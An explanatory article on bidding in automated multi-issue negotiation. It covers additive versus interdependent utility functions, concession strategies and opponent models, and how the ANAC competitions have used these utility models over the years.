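# Bidding in multi-issue negotiation when utility is not additive

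## Negotiating over several issues at once

Automated negotiation is a field of artificial intelligence that builds software agents to bargain on someone's behalf. The agents exchange proposals until they agree on one or give up. Researchers have built them to negotiate over freight, job contracts and which advertisements a news website shows.

When two parties negotiate over price alone, whatever one gains the other loses. Most deals involve other issues too. A shop and a customer may also have to agree on the payment method and the delivery date, and if they care about these issues to different degrees, each can concede on the ones that matter least to it. Both can then end up better off than if they had met halfway on every issue.

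An issue is one item under negotiation, such as the delivery date, and has a set of possible values. A bid is a complete proposed deal that gives every issue a value. The set of all possible bids is the outcome space. Its size is the product of the number of values for each issue, so it grows quickly as issues are added. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) lists the eight scenarios in the 2011 final of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which researchers have run every year since 2010. The smallest had one issue and three possible bids, a laptop purchase had three issues and 27 bids, and the largest, Energy, had eight issues and 390,625 bids. Eight issues with five values each produce that many bids. De Jonge's open textbook, *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), gained a chapter on large and complex domains in November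 2026.

### The rules of the exchange

One agent opens with a bid. The other can accept it, walk away, or make a counter-bid, which cancels the previous offer. The agents take turns until one accepts, one leaves or time runs out. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, credit this alternating-offers protocol to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who published on it in 1982. Negotiations among more than two parties can use a "stacked" version, in which any agent may accept the most recent offer or make a new one (*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, 2025). Agents can usually communicate only through bids, so an agent that cares more about delivery than price can't say so, and the other side has to infer it from the bids.

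Without a deadline, agents could negotiate indefinitely or make bids only to learn the other side's preferences. ANAC gave each agent its own three minutes in 2010, and gave each pair three minutes to share in 2011. The rules of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) instead fix a number of rounds that both agents know in advance. On a real clock, neither agent can tell how many turns are left, and if the clock is shared, an agent that computes for ten seconds takes that time from both. When the number of rounds is known, the agent that makes the final offer can treat it as an ultimatum.

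In some scenarios, deals also lose value over time. A discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a deal by *d*^*t*, where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. With *d* = 1, delay has no effect. The 2011 laptop scenario had a severe discount, with *d* = 0.424. A deal worth 0.9 before discounting was worth 0.38 at the deadline, while a deal worth 0.6 was worth 0.51 if the agents reached it a fifth of the way through.

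An agent that reaches no deal still has a fallback, such as buying the same laptop elsewhere. The utility of that fallback is the agent's reservation value, the least it should accept. ANL 2026 gives each of the two agents its own reservation value *r* and scores a deal of utility *u* as (*u* − *r*) / (max − *r*), where max is the utility of the agent's best possible bid. If max is 1, a deal of utility 0.7 scores 0.7 for an agent with a reservation value of 0 and 0.5 for one with a reservation value of 0.4.

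Both agents can see the whole outcome space, but each can see only its own utility function. The ANAC 2011 organisers did not reveal even how the opponent ranked the values of a single issue, and they gave no statistics for estimating it. The 2026 rules also hide the opponent's utility function and reservation value. Some agents have only partial information about their own side's preferences. Bagga and colleagues gave their agent a partial ranking of bids, and it had to find the utility function that best fitted that ranking.

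### Additive utility

Utility is a number, here between 0 and 1, for how much a bid is worth to an agent. The standard way to calculate it goes issue by issue:

u(x) = w₁·e₁(x₁) + w₂·e₂(x₂) + … + wₘ·eₘ(xₘ)

Here x is a bid over *m* issues and xᵢ is the value it gives to issue *i*. The evaluation function eᵢ scores that value on its own, usually from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ is the issue's importance relative to the others, and the weights add up to 1.

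The literature calls this linear additive utility. "Linear" refers to the sum, and the eᵢ can have any shape. Suppose a customer has a fitter coming on Wednesday to install a kitchen. Delivery on Wednesday might score 1, Tuesday 0.6 because the boxes would block the hall overnight, Thursday 0.1 and Friday 0. These scores don't lie on a straight line, but the utility function is still linear additive. The formula does require each day's score to stay the same whatever the rest of the deal looks like. If delivery has a weight of 0.7, moving from Wednesday to Tuesday lowers the customer's utility by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, whatever the price. A customer who would happily take a small order on Friday, but not a large one, has interdependent issues, and no choice of weights and scores can express that.

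Most utility models in the field are additive, according to *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), largely because they are easy to write down and compute with. Recent work on new kinds of negotiators still uses them. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses additive utilities for an agent that negotiates with a person. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models play a hiring manager and a job candidate. Each has a private table with a score for every option, and adds up the scores.

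### Splitting the difference and trading

Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating over price and delivery. The buyer wants a low price and fast delivery, and gives price a weight of 0.3 and delivery 0.7. The seller wants a high price and slow delivery, and gives price a weight of 0.8 and delivery 0.2. Each party's score on an issue rises linearly from 0 at the value it likes least to 1 at the value it likes most.

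| Price | Delivery | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buyer's favourite | buyer's favourite | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| halfway | halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| seller's favourite | buyer's favourite | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| buyer's favourite | seller's favourite | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| seller's favourite | seller's favourite | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Meeting halfway on every issue gives each side a utility of 0.5. If the buyer instead pays the full price and gets the fast delivery, the buyer has 0.7 and the seller 0.8. Negotiation researchers call such a swap logrolling. It works here because the buyer cares more about delivery and the seller cares more about price, even though they want opposite things on both issues. The opposite swap leaves both worse off than meeting halfway, and two agents that don't know each other's weights could agree to either one.

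The halfway deal is wasteful because another deal gives both parties more. A bid is Pareto optimal if no other bid makes one party better off without making the other worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such bids. In the example, the frontier has two stretches. On the first, delivery stays at the buyer's favourite while the price rises from the buyer's favourite to the seller's, and the seller gains 0.8 in utility for every 0.3 the buyer gives up. On the second, the price stays at the seller's favourite while delivery moves from the buyer's favourite to the seller's, and the seller gains only 0.2 for every 0.7 the buyer gives up. The two stretches meet in a corner at the swap.

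Every bid on the frontier is efficient, including the two in which one side gets nothing, so efficiency alone is not enough to choose a deal. One common measure is social welfare, the sum of the two utilities, which is 1.5 at the swap and 1.0 at the halfway deal. Another is the product of the two utilities, which is highest at the Nash point. For a given sum, the product is lower the more lopsided the deal, and it is zero if either side gets nothing. In the example the Nash point is again the swap, with a product of 0.56.

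When the parties have reservation values, the Nash product multiplies their gains above those values, which can move the Nash point. If the buyer has a rival offer worth 0.6 and the seller has no fallback, the swap gains the buyer only 0.1, for a product of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the price moves only two thirds of the way to the seller's favourite, the buyer has 0.8 and the seller about 0.53, and the product reaches its maximum of about 0.107. The buyer's outside option therefore lowers the price. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2020) omits reservation values from its experiments for simplicity and uses the plain product of utilities.

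As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts, John Nash showed in 1950 that the Nash point follows from a few axioms about what rational bargainers should agree on. In 1982 Rubinstein reached essentially the same solution as the only stable outcome when two players alternate offers and both lose by delay. Both calculations require both parties' preferences, and a negotiating agent doesn't know the other side's. Researchers can compute the Nash point afterward and measure how close the agents came.

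### What an agent does on its turn

In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues split a negotiating agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance rule. A tournament can show which agent scores highest without showing why, but separating the parts lets a researcher replace one and see how the result changes.

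The bidding strategy has to decide how much to ask for, and most simply it lets the clock decide. The agent keeps a target utility, the utility it currently demands from a bid, and lowers it as the deadline nears:

target(t) = max − (max − min) · t^(1/β)

As before, *t* is the share of the time that has passed. The agent opens by demanding max, often 1, and ends at min, which should be no lower than its reservation value. The term t^(1/β) is the share of the distance from max to min that it has conceded, and β sets how late it concedes. Such time-dependent tactics go back to *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998). The table shows the target for an agent with max = 1 and min = 0.5.

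| Time passed | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| half | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| nine tenths | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent with β below 1 concedes almost nothing until the end of the negotiation. It is called a Boulware agent, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making one offer and sticking to it. An agent with β above 1 is called a conceder.

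*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) points out that Faratin and colleagues left the choice of β to the designer and named it as an open problem. Changing β during the talks can make an agent take back concessions. For example, an agent that switches from β = 1 to β = 0.2 halfway through raises its target from 0.75 to 0.98. In freight, where prices move during the talks, a β tied to the current price gap can cause the same problem by producing an offer lower than the previous one.

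Baarslag and colleagues tested the 2011 ANAC finalists against two simple opponents. Against one that conceded steadily, an agent's score was closely tied to how much it conceded, and the best agents left most of the conceding to the opponent. The link was weaker against a Hardliner, which never concedes. Some finalists conceded to secure an agreement, while others held out and risked a payoff of zero. Bagga and colleagues later replaced the fixed curve with a neural network trained to predict the target from the state of the negotiation. In their 2020 simulations, the agent achieved higher utility for itself and higher social welfare than winners of earlier ANAC tournaments.

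An agent with a target utility still has to choose a bid, because several bids can match the target. Suppose the buyer in the example has lowered its target to 0.7. The swap is worth 0.7 to the buyer, and so is a deal at the buyer's favourite price with delivery three sevenths of the way to what the seller wants. These bids belong to the same iso-utility set, the set of all bids worth the same to one agent. The buyer has no reason to prefer either, but the seller gets 0.8 from the swap and less than 0.09 from the other. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* uses a classification of moves by Hindriks and colleagues. They call replacing the second bid with the swap a "nice" move, because the opponent gains and the agent's own utility does not change. In the same classification, a concession lowers the agent's own utility and raises the opponent's.

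The agent needs an estimate of the other side's utility function, called an opponent model, to find the nice moves. A frequency model counts how often each value appears in the opponent's bids and treats the common values as the preferred ones. Hindriks and Tykhonov used Bayesian learning to estimate the opponent's weights and evaluation functions, and their agent then offered Pareto-efficient bids at its own target utility.

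An agent can also use an accurate model of its opponent to exploit that opponent. If the seller works out that the buyer cares mostly about delivery, it can hold back on delivery and demand a lot in return. In ANL 2026, the two agents divide one extra point, on top of their gain from the deal, in proportion to how well each has estimated the other's ranking of bids. An agent therefore earns more of that point by estimating its opponent's ranking accurately and by bidding in a way that misleads its opponent about its own.

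An agent uses an acceptance rule to decide whether to take the opponent's latest offer. The obvious rule is to accept if that offer is worth at least as much to the agent as the bid it is about to make. Near the deadline this can be too strict, because a mediocre deal is usually better than none. Renting and colleagues therefore added a second condition that applies only in the last tenth of the time or less. Under it, the agent accepts an offer that is at least as good as the best, or the average, of recent offers from the opponent.

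Each part of the agent has its own settings, which Renting and colleagues tuned with an automatic configuration program instead of by hand. Testing one combination of settings against all 20 training opponents in all 56 training scenarios, at one minute per negotiation, would have taken more than 18 hours, so the program dropped poor combinations early. In a tournament with opponents and scenarios not used in training, the configured agent earned 5.1% more than the runner-up. Without that agent in the tournament, the winner earned about 0.01% more than the next agent.

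## Why competitions use additive utility

A weighted sum can represent only some preferences. Decision theorists worked out which ones long before the first tournament for negotiating agents, and the standard account is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The conditions that preferences must meet are stricter if utility has to measure how much better one bid is than another, rather than only rank the bids.

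### When a weighted sum is correct

If only the ranking of bids matters, the condition for using a weighted sum is preferential independence. A group of issues is preferentially independent of the rest if the party ranks the possible settlements of that group the same way however the other issues are settled. When at least three issues matter and every group passes this test, some weighted sum ranks all the bids correctly. Two issues need a further condition. The proof assumes that issues vary continuously. With only a few separate values per issue, as in most negotiation scenarios, preferences can pass every such test and still fit no weighted sum.

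A couple booking a wedding venue negotiates over the month and whether to hold the party in the garden or the hall. They prefer the garden in June and the hall in January. Additive utility cannot represent these preferences, because the couple's ranking of the two places depends on the month.

A negotiating agent's utility function usually has to rank gambles as well as bids. Turning down a decent offer to hold out for a better one is a gamble, because the talks may fail and leave the agent with its reservation value. Suppose a party's utility is the product of two scores. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks the bids in the same order, but an agent using the sum would misjudge its gambles, and the Nash point could move.

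For gambles the condition is additive independence. The party must care only about the chance of getting each value on each issue, and not about which values arrive together. With two issues, imagine one coin toss between a deal that is good on both and a deal that is bad on both, and another between the two mixed deals. Each toss gives an even chance of the good value on either issue, so a party with additive utility must be indifferent between them. In symbols, for any two values a and a′ of one issue and b and b′ of another, with the rest of the deal fixed:

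u(a, b) + u(a′, b′) = u(a, b′) + u(a′, b)

The utility function is additive, meaning that some choice of weights and scores fits it, if and only if this holds for every pair of issues and every choice of values.

A print shop buying paper can meet the condition for additive utility. Suppose it negotiates over the price, who takes away the empty pallets and who unloads the lorry. Removing the pallets would cost the shop €80 and unloading would cost it €120, and neither amount depends on the other or on the price. Suppose one coin toss decides whether the supplier does both jobs or neither, and another decides which one of the two it does. The first saves the shop €200 or nothing, and the second saves it €80 or €120. Both save €100 on average, so a shop that can easily absorb a loss of €200 has no reason to prefer either.

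A speaker hiring a projector and a screen might value both together at 1, either alone at 0.1 and neither at 0. Each item is worth having whether or not the speaker has the other, so the ranking on each issue never changes. The equation still fails, because 1 + 0 is not 0.1 + 0.1. Asking the speaker only to rank the options on each issue would not reveal this.

One extra number would repair the speaker's case. Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition, utility independence, under which the party's attitude to gambles on one issue does not depend on the value of the other. For two issues it gives

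u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + k₁₂·u₁·u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the scores on the two issues. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.1 and k₁₂ = 0.8, the formula reproduces the speaker's utilities. For more issues, a strong version of the condition leads to a multiplicative formula with only one more free number than the weighted sum has. The best value on each issue is still the best whatever the rest of the deal contains. So a short description and an easily found best bid, two of the usual arguments for additive utility, don't single it out.

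### What the sum saves

Specifying a separate utility for every bid is impractical in a large domain. For 10 issues with 10 values each, an additive function needs 110 numbers (100 scores and 10 weights), while a table of every bid's utility needs 10 billion. A person who rated one bid per second without sleeping would take about 317 years to fill in the table. An agent that can look up the utility of any single bid, but can't see the formula, can reconstruct an additive function with only 91 look-ups, one for a starting bid and nine for changes to each of the ten issues. It can then calculate the utility of any other bid by adding the effects of those changes.

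With additive utility, the agent finds its best bid by picking the highest-scoring value on each issue, which means reading 100 scores. In a free-form table, it would have to check all 10 billion entries, because the utility of one bid doesn't constrain the utility of any other.

Additive utility helps even more with guessing what the opponent wants. In an additive function a value has the same score in every bid, so a single offer is evidence about every other bid that shares a value with it. *ANAC 2017* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, Rubick, that relied on this. Rubick used a frequency model to look for bids that met its own target and contained as many of its opponents' common values as possible, and it came third on individual utility. ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* gives entrants example agents that also use a frequency model. If the opponent's preferences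 were an arbitrary table, an offer would reveal something about that one bid but nothing about bids that share values with it, and an agent could learn little in three minutes of bargaining.

Competitions use additive utility partly because they need to compare agents. Fujita, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017) complain in *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)* that researchers had been testing their agents in improvised environments, which made the results hard to compare. ANAC gave them a shared platform, Genius, and a growing stock of scenarios. An additive scenario suits that purpose well because it is a short list of numbers that any entrant's agent can read and the organisers can reuse for years.

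Theorists have also used additive utility. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006) choose it because it is the most common form in the theory that Keeney and Raiffa set out, and because it makes trade-offs between issues easy enough to compute exactly. They write that any other form would require approximation methods, and that which method works depends on the function.

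### Additive trade-offs can still be hard

An agent can easily find its own favourite bid, but the opponent will rarely accept it. The harder task is to find the agent's best bid among those that give the opponent enough utility.

Fatima and colleagues study this in a simplified bargaining game. Two agents divide several pies, one for each issue. Each has a weight for every pie and knows the other's weights. They take turns making offers for a fixed number of rounds, and the pies lose value every round. Both agents reason backwards from the deadline. In the last round, the agent making the offer takes everything, since the other gets nothing by refusing. One round earlier, the agent making the offer has to give the other as much as it would get by waiting. Many packages do that, and the agent picks the one that is best for itself. Repeating this reasoning back to the first round gives the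 opening offer, which the other agent accepts.

Picking that package is the hard part, and how hard it is depends on whether the agents can split an issue. The 2006 paper assumes they can, in which case a simple rule is exact. The agent first concedes the issue on which it loses the least utility for each unit the opponent gains, continues through the other issues in increasing order of that ratio, and stops partway through an issue once the opponent has enough. The computing time grows only with the number of issues times the number of rounds.

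A year later, in *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2007) studied issues that must go entirely to one side or the other, for which the simple rule fails. Suppose two partners are closing a workshop and have to divide a van, a lathe and the remaining stock.

| Item | Worth to the first partner | Worth to the second partner | First partner's loss per unit the second gains |
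|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Lathe | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Stock | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The talks have two rounds, and the first partner makes the opening offer. Everything loses half its value if the talks go to the second round, where the second partner would take it all, for a utility of (9 + 6 + 4) / 2 = 9.5. The opening offer therefore has to give the second partner a utility of 9.5.

If the partners could split the items, the first would give up the van and a twelfth of the lathe, and keep 6.67 points. They can't, and the van alone leaves the second partner half a point short. The simple rule goes down the list, so it gives away the van first and then adds the lathe, which leaves the first partner with only 3. The best offer is to keep the van, worth 5 to the first partner, and give away the lathe and the stock, worth 10 to the second.

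This is a version of the 0-1 knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose whole items that reach a required total on one measure while keeping their total on another as low as possible. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of items. Three items can be divided between two agents in eight ways, sixteen in 65,536 ways (the number of bids in the largest scenarios of ANAC 2015), and forty in about a trillion. Fatima and colleagues conclude in the 2007 paper that finding the equilibrium offers is NP-hard even when both agents know everything about each other.

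They also get around this with a known approximation method for the knapsack problem. It finds a package within any chosen relative error ε of the best one, in time proportional to the number of issues times the number of rounds, divided by ε². Halving ε therefore makes the computation take about four times as long. They prove that offers computed this way form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain more than ε by departing from its strategy.

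Bidding with additive utility is not trivial, but the NP-hardness result describes the worst case, and knapsack problems are among the easiest NP-hard problems. If the weights are modest whole numbers, or the agent rounds them to three decimals, dynamic programming solves the resulting problem exactly and quickly. In a real negotiation, the agent's bigger problem is that it doesn't know the opponent's weights.

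The 2006 paper also covers interdependent issues, but only in a limited form. The value of a share in one issue depends on how it compares with the shares in the others. Added up, these comparisons reduce to a single weight per issue, some of them possibly negative. The total is therefore still a weighted sum, so the simple rule still works. For truly nonlinear utility functions, Fatima and colleagues expect the agents to need approximations, and they no longer guarantee that the agreed deal is Pareto optimal.

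### Utility models in ANAC, year by year

ANAC's organisers add something new every year to make the competition more realistic and to push entrants towards more flexible agents (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*). The following record of the first eight editions comes from that overview and the organisers' chapters on 2015 and 2017.

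| Year | What was new | Utility model |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The competition itself | Additive |
| 2011 | Deals that lose value over time | Additive |
| 2012 | Reservation values | Additive |
| 2013 | Learning from earlier bidding | Additive |
| 2014 | Nonlinear utility and very large outcome spaces | Nonlinear |
| 2015 | Three parties at the table | Additive |
| 2016 | Multiparty talks in more complex settings | Nonlinear in the organisers' plans |
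| 2017 | Repeated talks with the same opponents | Additive |

Additive utility was the rule in at least six of the eight years. The 2014 announcement (Fujita 2014, *Call for Participation*) listed nonlinear functions and larger outcome spaces as separate challenges, but entrants faced both at once. Fujita and colleagues write that the functions were "linear again" in 2015, but don't explain why. The most likely reason is that each agent now faced two opponents at the same time, which made the task hard enough. The organisers dropped only the interactions between issues and still used some large outcome spaces, which ranged from five to 65,536 bids in 2015 and from 80 to 40,320 in 2017.

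The label "linear additive" is less informative for the 2024 Automated Negotiation League (ANL). The ANL tutorial gives each agent a utility function of that type, but every scenario has a single issue, so the sum has one term. Any function of one issue is additive in that sense. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023) describes the task as dividing a pie in 10 to 100,000 possible ways. In some scenarios an agent's utility rises linearly with its share, and in others it follows a curve or a series of straight segments. Each agent knew its opponent's utility function but had to estimate the opponent's reservation value. The 2024 competition tested how agents bargain over a single quantity, so it offers no evidence for or against weighted sums.

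The 2025 league moved to a series of deals with different opponents, which ANAC (2025) calls "sequential multi-deal negotiation". The value of one deal can depend on the others, so entrants had to allow for both independent and dependent deals. *CARC2025*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, presents an agent that treats each negotiation separately when the deals are independent and otherwise evaluates whole combinations of deals.

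In 2026 the league returned to negotiations between two agents over several issues. ANAC's rules do not specify the form of each agent's utility function, but the practice material suggests that it is still additive. The seven sample scenarios, including Laptop, Camera and Car, have the same names as seven of the eight scenarios from the 2011 final, which all had additive utility. The frequency model in the example agents also scores each issue separately.

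The supply chain league is the lasting exception. It has been part of ANAC since 2019, and its agents manage factories that buy inputs from some agents and sell products to others. A manager can conduct several negotiations at once, and ANAC's *Call for Submissions* for 2026 describes the manager's utility functions for them as "in general interdependent". For example, a contract to sell a hundred units is worth little to a factory without the materials to make them, and a second load of materials is worth little without orders for the extra products. ANAC (2026) expects to run the league again in 2027.

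It is fair to call additive utility usual in ANAC's main event for the years when agents negotiated several issues in one deal. That description does not fit the competition as a whole since 2019, and it fits the 2024 and 2025 editions of the main league poorly.

### The case against the habit

ANAC's organisers say they want agents that work in realistic environments, but the issues people bargain over are often not additively independent. Flights have to match hotel dates, and a warranty is worth more on a used machine than on a new one. If an agent's owner has such preferences but its designer assumed a weighted sum, the agent will sometimes propose bids that its owner would dislike, even if it makes no bargaining errors.

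Using additive utility also limits what researchers can learn from the tournaments. Baarslag and colleagues found in the first six editions that no strategy won everywhere, and that an agent's performance depended on the size of the outcome space, how opposed the parties' interests were and how the opponent behaved. Five of those six editions had no interactions between issues, so the tournaments could hardly have shown how much interactions matter. The results are usefully comparable, but only for the kind of preference that the agents shared.

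Some of the convenience of additive utility also matters less than it seems. PonPokoAgent, which won the individual category in 2017 with an average utility of 0.75, listed every possible bid at the start. It then chose at random among those whose utility fell between upper and lower limits that changed over time. This procedure doesn't require additive utility, and the agent Aydoğan and colleagues describe has no model of what its opponents want. It needed an outcome space small enough to list, so it would have run unchanged on interdependent issues, at least up to 40,320 bids.

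The best defence of the weighted sum is that the scenario's designer decides what counts as an issue. If delivery day and order size interact, the designer can merge them into one issue with values such as "small order on Friday", and the utility function is additive again. Merging two of the ten issues in the earlier example raises the count from 110 numbers to 189, which is still manageable. But the merged issue has 100 values, most of which will never appear in the opponent's offers, so counting how often each one appears reveals little about the opponent's preferences. Merging three issues takes 1,078 numbers. If each issue interacts only with the next one in a chain, the chain still connects all ten, so merging until nothing interacts requires the full table of 10 billion entries.

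## Preferences in which the issues depend on each other

Negotiation researchers call three kinds of utility function "nonlinear". Some are weighted sums in which the score on an issue follows a curve. Others apply a further function, such as an exponential, to a weighted sum. In the rest, the issues interact, so what a party wants on one issue depends on what it gets on another. Agents can handle curves and transformed sums with small changes to the methods for additive utility, but those methods can fail entirely when issues interact.

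### Curves and transformed sums

The customer waiting for a kitchen fitter had a curved score for the delivery day, but the utility function was still additive. A curve can still change which deals are good. In the earlier talks over price and delivery, each party's score rose in a straight line, and meeting halfway on both issues gave each of them 0.5. Suppose instead that each score is the square root of the share of the issue that the party wins. Meeting halfway then gives both parties 0.71, compared with 0.7 and 0.8 for the swap, so it is almost as good as trading. Because utility is still additive, each party can find its favourite bid one issue at a time.

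Now suppose that the scores are linear again, but the buyer's utility is the cube of the weighted sum. The best bid is still worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the ranking of the bids is unchanged, but the utility of the swap falls from 0.7 to 0.34. Þórsson (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Modeling Uncertain Constraint-Based Utility Functions with Quadratic Polynomials*, calls utility ordinal if only the order of the bids matters and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps matter too. Negotiating agents need cardinal utility because they multiply utilities to find the Nash point and compare utilities with a target.

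Cubing the buyer's utility changes both the Nash point and the pace of concession, although the buyer ranks the deals exactly as before. The Nash point was the swap, in which the buyer pays the seller's favourite price. With the cubed utility, the product is highest when the price moves only five sixths of the way there. The pace of concession changes even more, and the buyer concedes much more slowly on the same concession curve. Suppose the buyer's target falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 and the buyer gives way on price first. Halfway through the talks, when the target is 0.75, a buyer using the plain weighted sum offers to move the price five sixths of the way. With the cubed sum, the buyer offers to move it 30% of the way at that point and only 69% by the deadline.

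Some tests of "nonlinear" negotiation use functions of this type. Þórsson describes a protocol by Li, Hadfi and Ito that splits a negotiation into smaller ones. They tested it on six issues, with an exponential of a sum as each agent's utility, and splitting raised social welfare and saved time. But an exponential of a weighted sum ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum itself, so the test can't show how the protocol would cope when a party's favourite value on one issue depends on the value of another.

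### Four bids that no weighted sum can rank

The couple looking for a wedding venue have preferences of this kind. They can marry in June (A) or January (B) and hold the party in the garden (X) or the hall (Y). The table gives their utilities, the closest additive approximation to those utilities, and the utilities of the venue's owner, who can easily sell June dates and would rather not put up a tent.

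| Bid | Couple | Couple, best additive fit | Venue | Product of true utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX: June, garden | 1.0 | 0.675 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| BY: January, hall | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| BX: January, garden | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| AY: June, hall | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

As before, no weighted sum can rank the couple's bids. Applying an increasing function to the sum doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the bids.

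The table shows the additive fit with the smallest squared errors. It uses the couple's average utility for each value, which is 0.6 for June, 0.55 for January, 0.65 for the garden and 0.5 for the hall. The estimate for a bid is the sum of its two averages minus the overall average, 0.575. Every estimate is wrong by 0.325, and the couple's second-best bid, January in the hall, drops to last place. That bid is also the Nash point and has the highest social welfare. An agent that relied on the fit would propose January in the garden before January in the hall, although the couple value the garden bid at only 0.3 and the venue values it at 0.4.

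The venue's utilities aren't additive either, since 0.1 + 0.9 is not 0.4 + 0.3. But the venue prefers January whichever space the couple use, and the hall whatever the month, so two points for January and one for the hall would rank its bids correctly. Its utility is a transformed sum, and the best additive fit keeps the bids in the right order and is off by only 0.075 on each. When choosing bids, a designer could safely approximate the venue's preferences with a weighted sum, but not the couple's.

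If the couple start from January in the hall, changing only the month (0.2) or only the place (0.3) lowers their utility, but changing both raises it to 1.0. January in the hall is therefore a local optimum, meaning a bid that no change to a single issue improves. When issues take discrete values, an additive utility function has no local optima other than its best bids. When issues interact, a method that improves one issue at a time can get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best bid.

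The value of an option on one issue can depend on what is chosen for another. *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein, 2007) gives the example of car designers, who can't simply add the values of a carburettor and an engine, because the value of each depends on how well it fits the other. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of a couch whose worth depends on the chair that will stand next to it.

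Interactions can also distort the Pareto frontier. Fujita (2011), in *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space*, shows that there can be several Nash points, all of them poor choices for social welfare and fairness. Suppose four deals on the frontier give the two parties (1.0, 0.35), (0.9, 0.4), (0.59, 0.59) and (0.4, 0.9). The second and fourth are both Nash points because they tie for the highest product, 0.36. The equal deal, (0.59, 0.59), has a product of 0.348, and the deal with the highest sum, (1.0, 0.35), has a product of 0.35, so neither is a Nash point. Such ties can also occur in additive scenarios with only a few values per issue, but with interactions they can occur even if the parties can divide every issue as finely as they like.

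In a small outcome space, an agent with a nonlinear utility function can compare every bid, although Fatima and colleagues expect such agents to need approximations. In a large one, the difficulty of choosing a bid depends on the form of the utility function, and researchers have used several forms.

### Terms for pairs and larger groups

The most direct repair is to add a term for each combination that matters. Let *j* be 1 for January and 0 for June, and *h* be 1 for the hall and 0 for the garden. The couple's utility is then

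u = 1.0 − 0.7·j − 0.8·h + 1.3·j·h

and the venue's is 0.1 + 0.3·j + 0.2·h + 0.3·j·h. January alone costs the couple 0.7 and the hall alone costs them 0.8, but choosing both earns back 1.3, enough to outweigh either loss. The venue's pair term has the same sign as its other terms, so it only strengthens preferences that the venue already had.

The general version for yes/no issues is k-additive utility, which *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* writes as

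U = Σ αᵢ·xᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ + Σ αᵢⱼₖ·xᵢ·xⱼ·xₖ + …

Each xᵢ is 1 if the deal includes item *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum contains the items' separate values, the second the effects of pairs, and the third the effects of triples. *k* is the size of the largest group that has its own term, so utility is additive when *k* = 1. A positive interaction term means the items are worth more together, and a negative one means they are substitutes.

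*Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs* (Robu, Somefun and La Poutré, 2005) gives a small example. A buyer values item 1 at $7 and item 2 at $5, but having both reduces their combined value by $5. Items 3 and 4 are worth nothing alone, and each adds $4 if the buyer also has item 2. Every item costs the seller $2. The gain from a deal is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines how the buyer and seller share it.

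| Bundle | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $2 | $5 |
| 1, 2 | $7 | $4 | $3 |
| 2, 3 | $9 | $4 | $5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | $13 | $6 | $7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | $15 | $8 | $7 |

Items 1 and 2 are each worth more than they cost when judged separately, and items 3 and 4 are not. But selling the buyer items 1 and 2 yields a gain of $3, less than selling item 1 alone. Item 1 alone is a local optimum, since adding any one other item cuts the gain to $3. Robu and colleagues name items 2, 3 and 4 as the best bundle, and selling all four does equally well.

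Robu and La Poutré (2006) note in *Retrieving the Structure of Utility Graphs Used In Multi-Item Negotiation* that, with a large enough *k*, the formula can express any preferences over yes/no issues. It can also become very long. For 100 issues, additive utility needs 100 numbers, but adding pairs brings the total to 5,050, and adding triples brings it to 166,750. Robu and La Poutré add that finding the best outcome can be hard even with *k* = 2. Standard network-flow methods find the best bid quickly if all the pair terms are positive, but the problem is NP-hard in general if some are negative.

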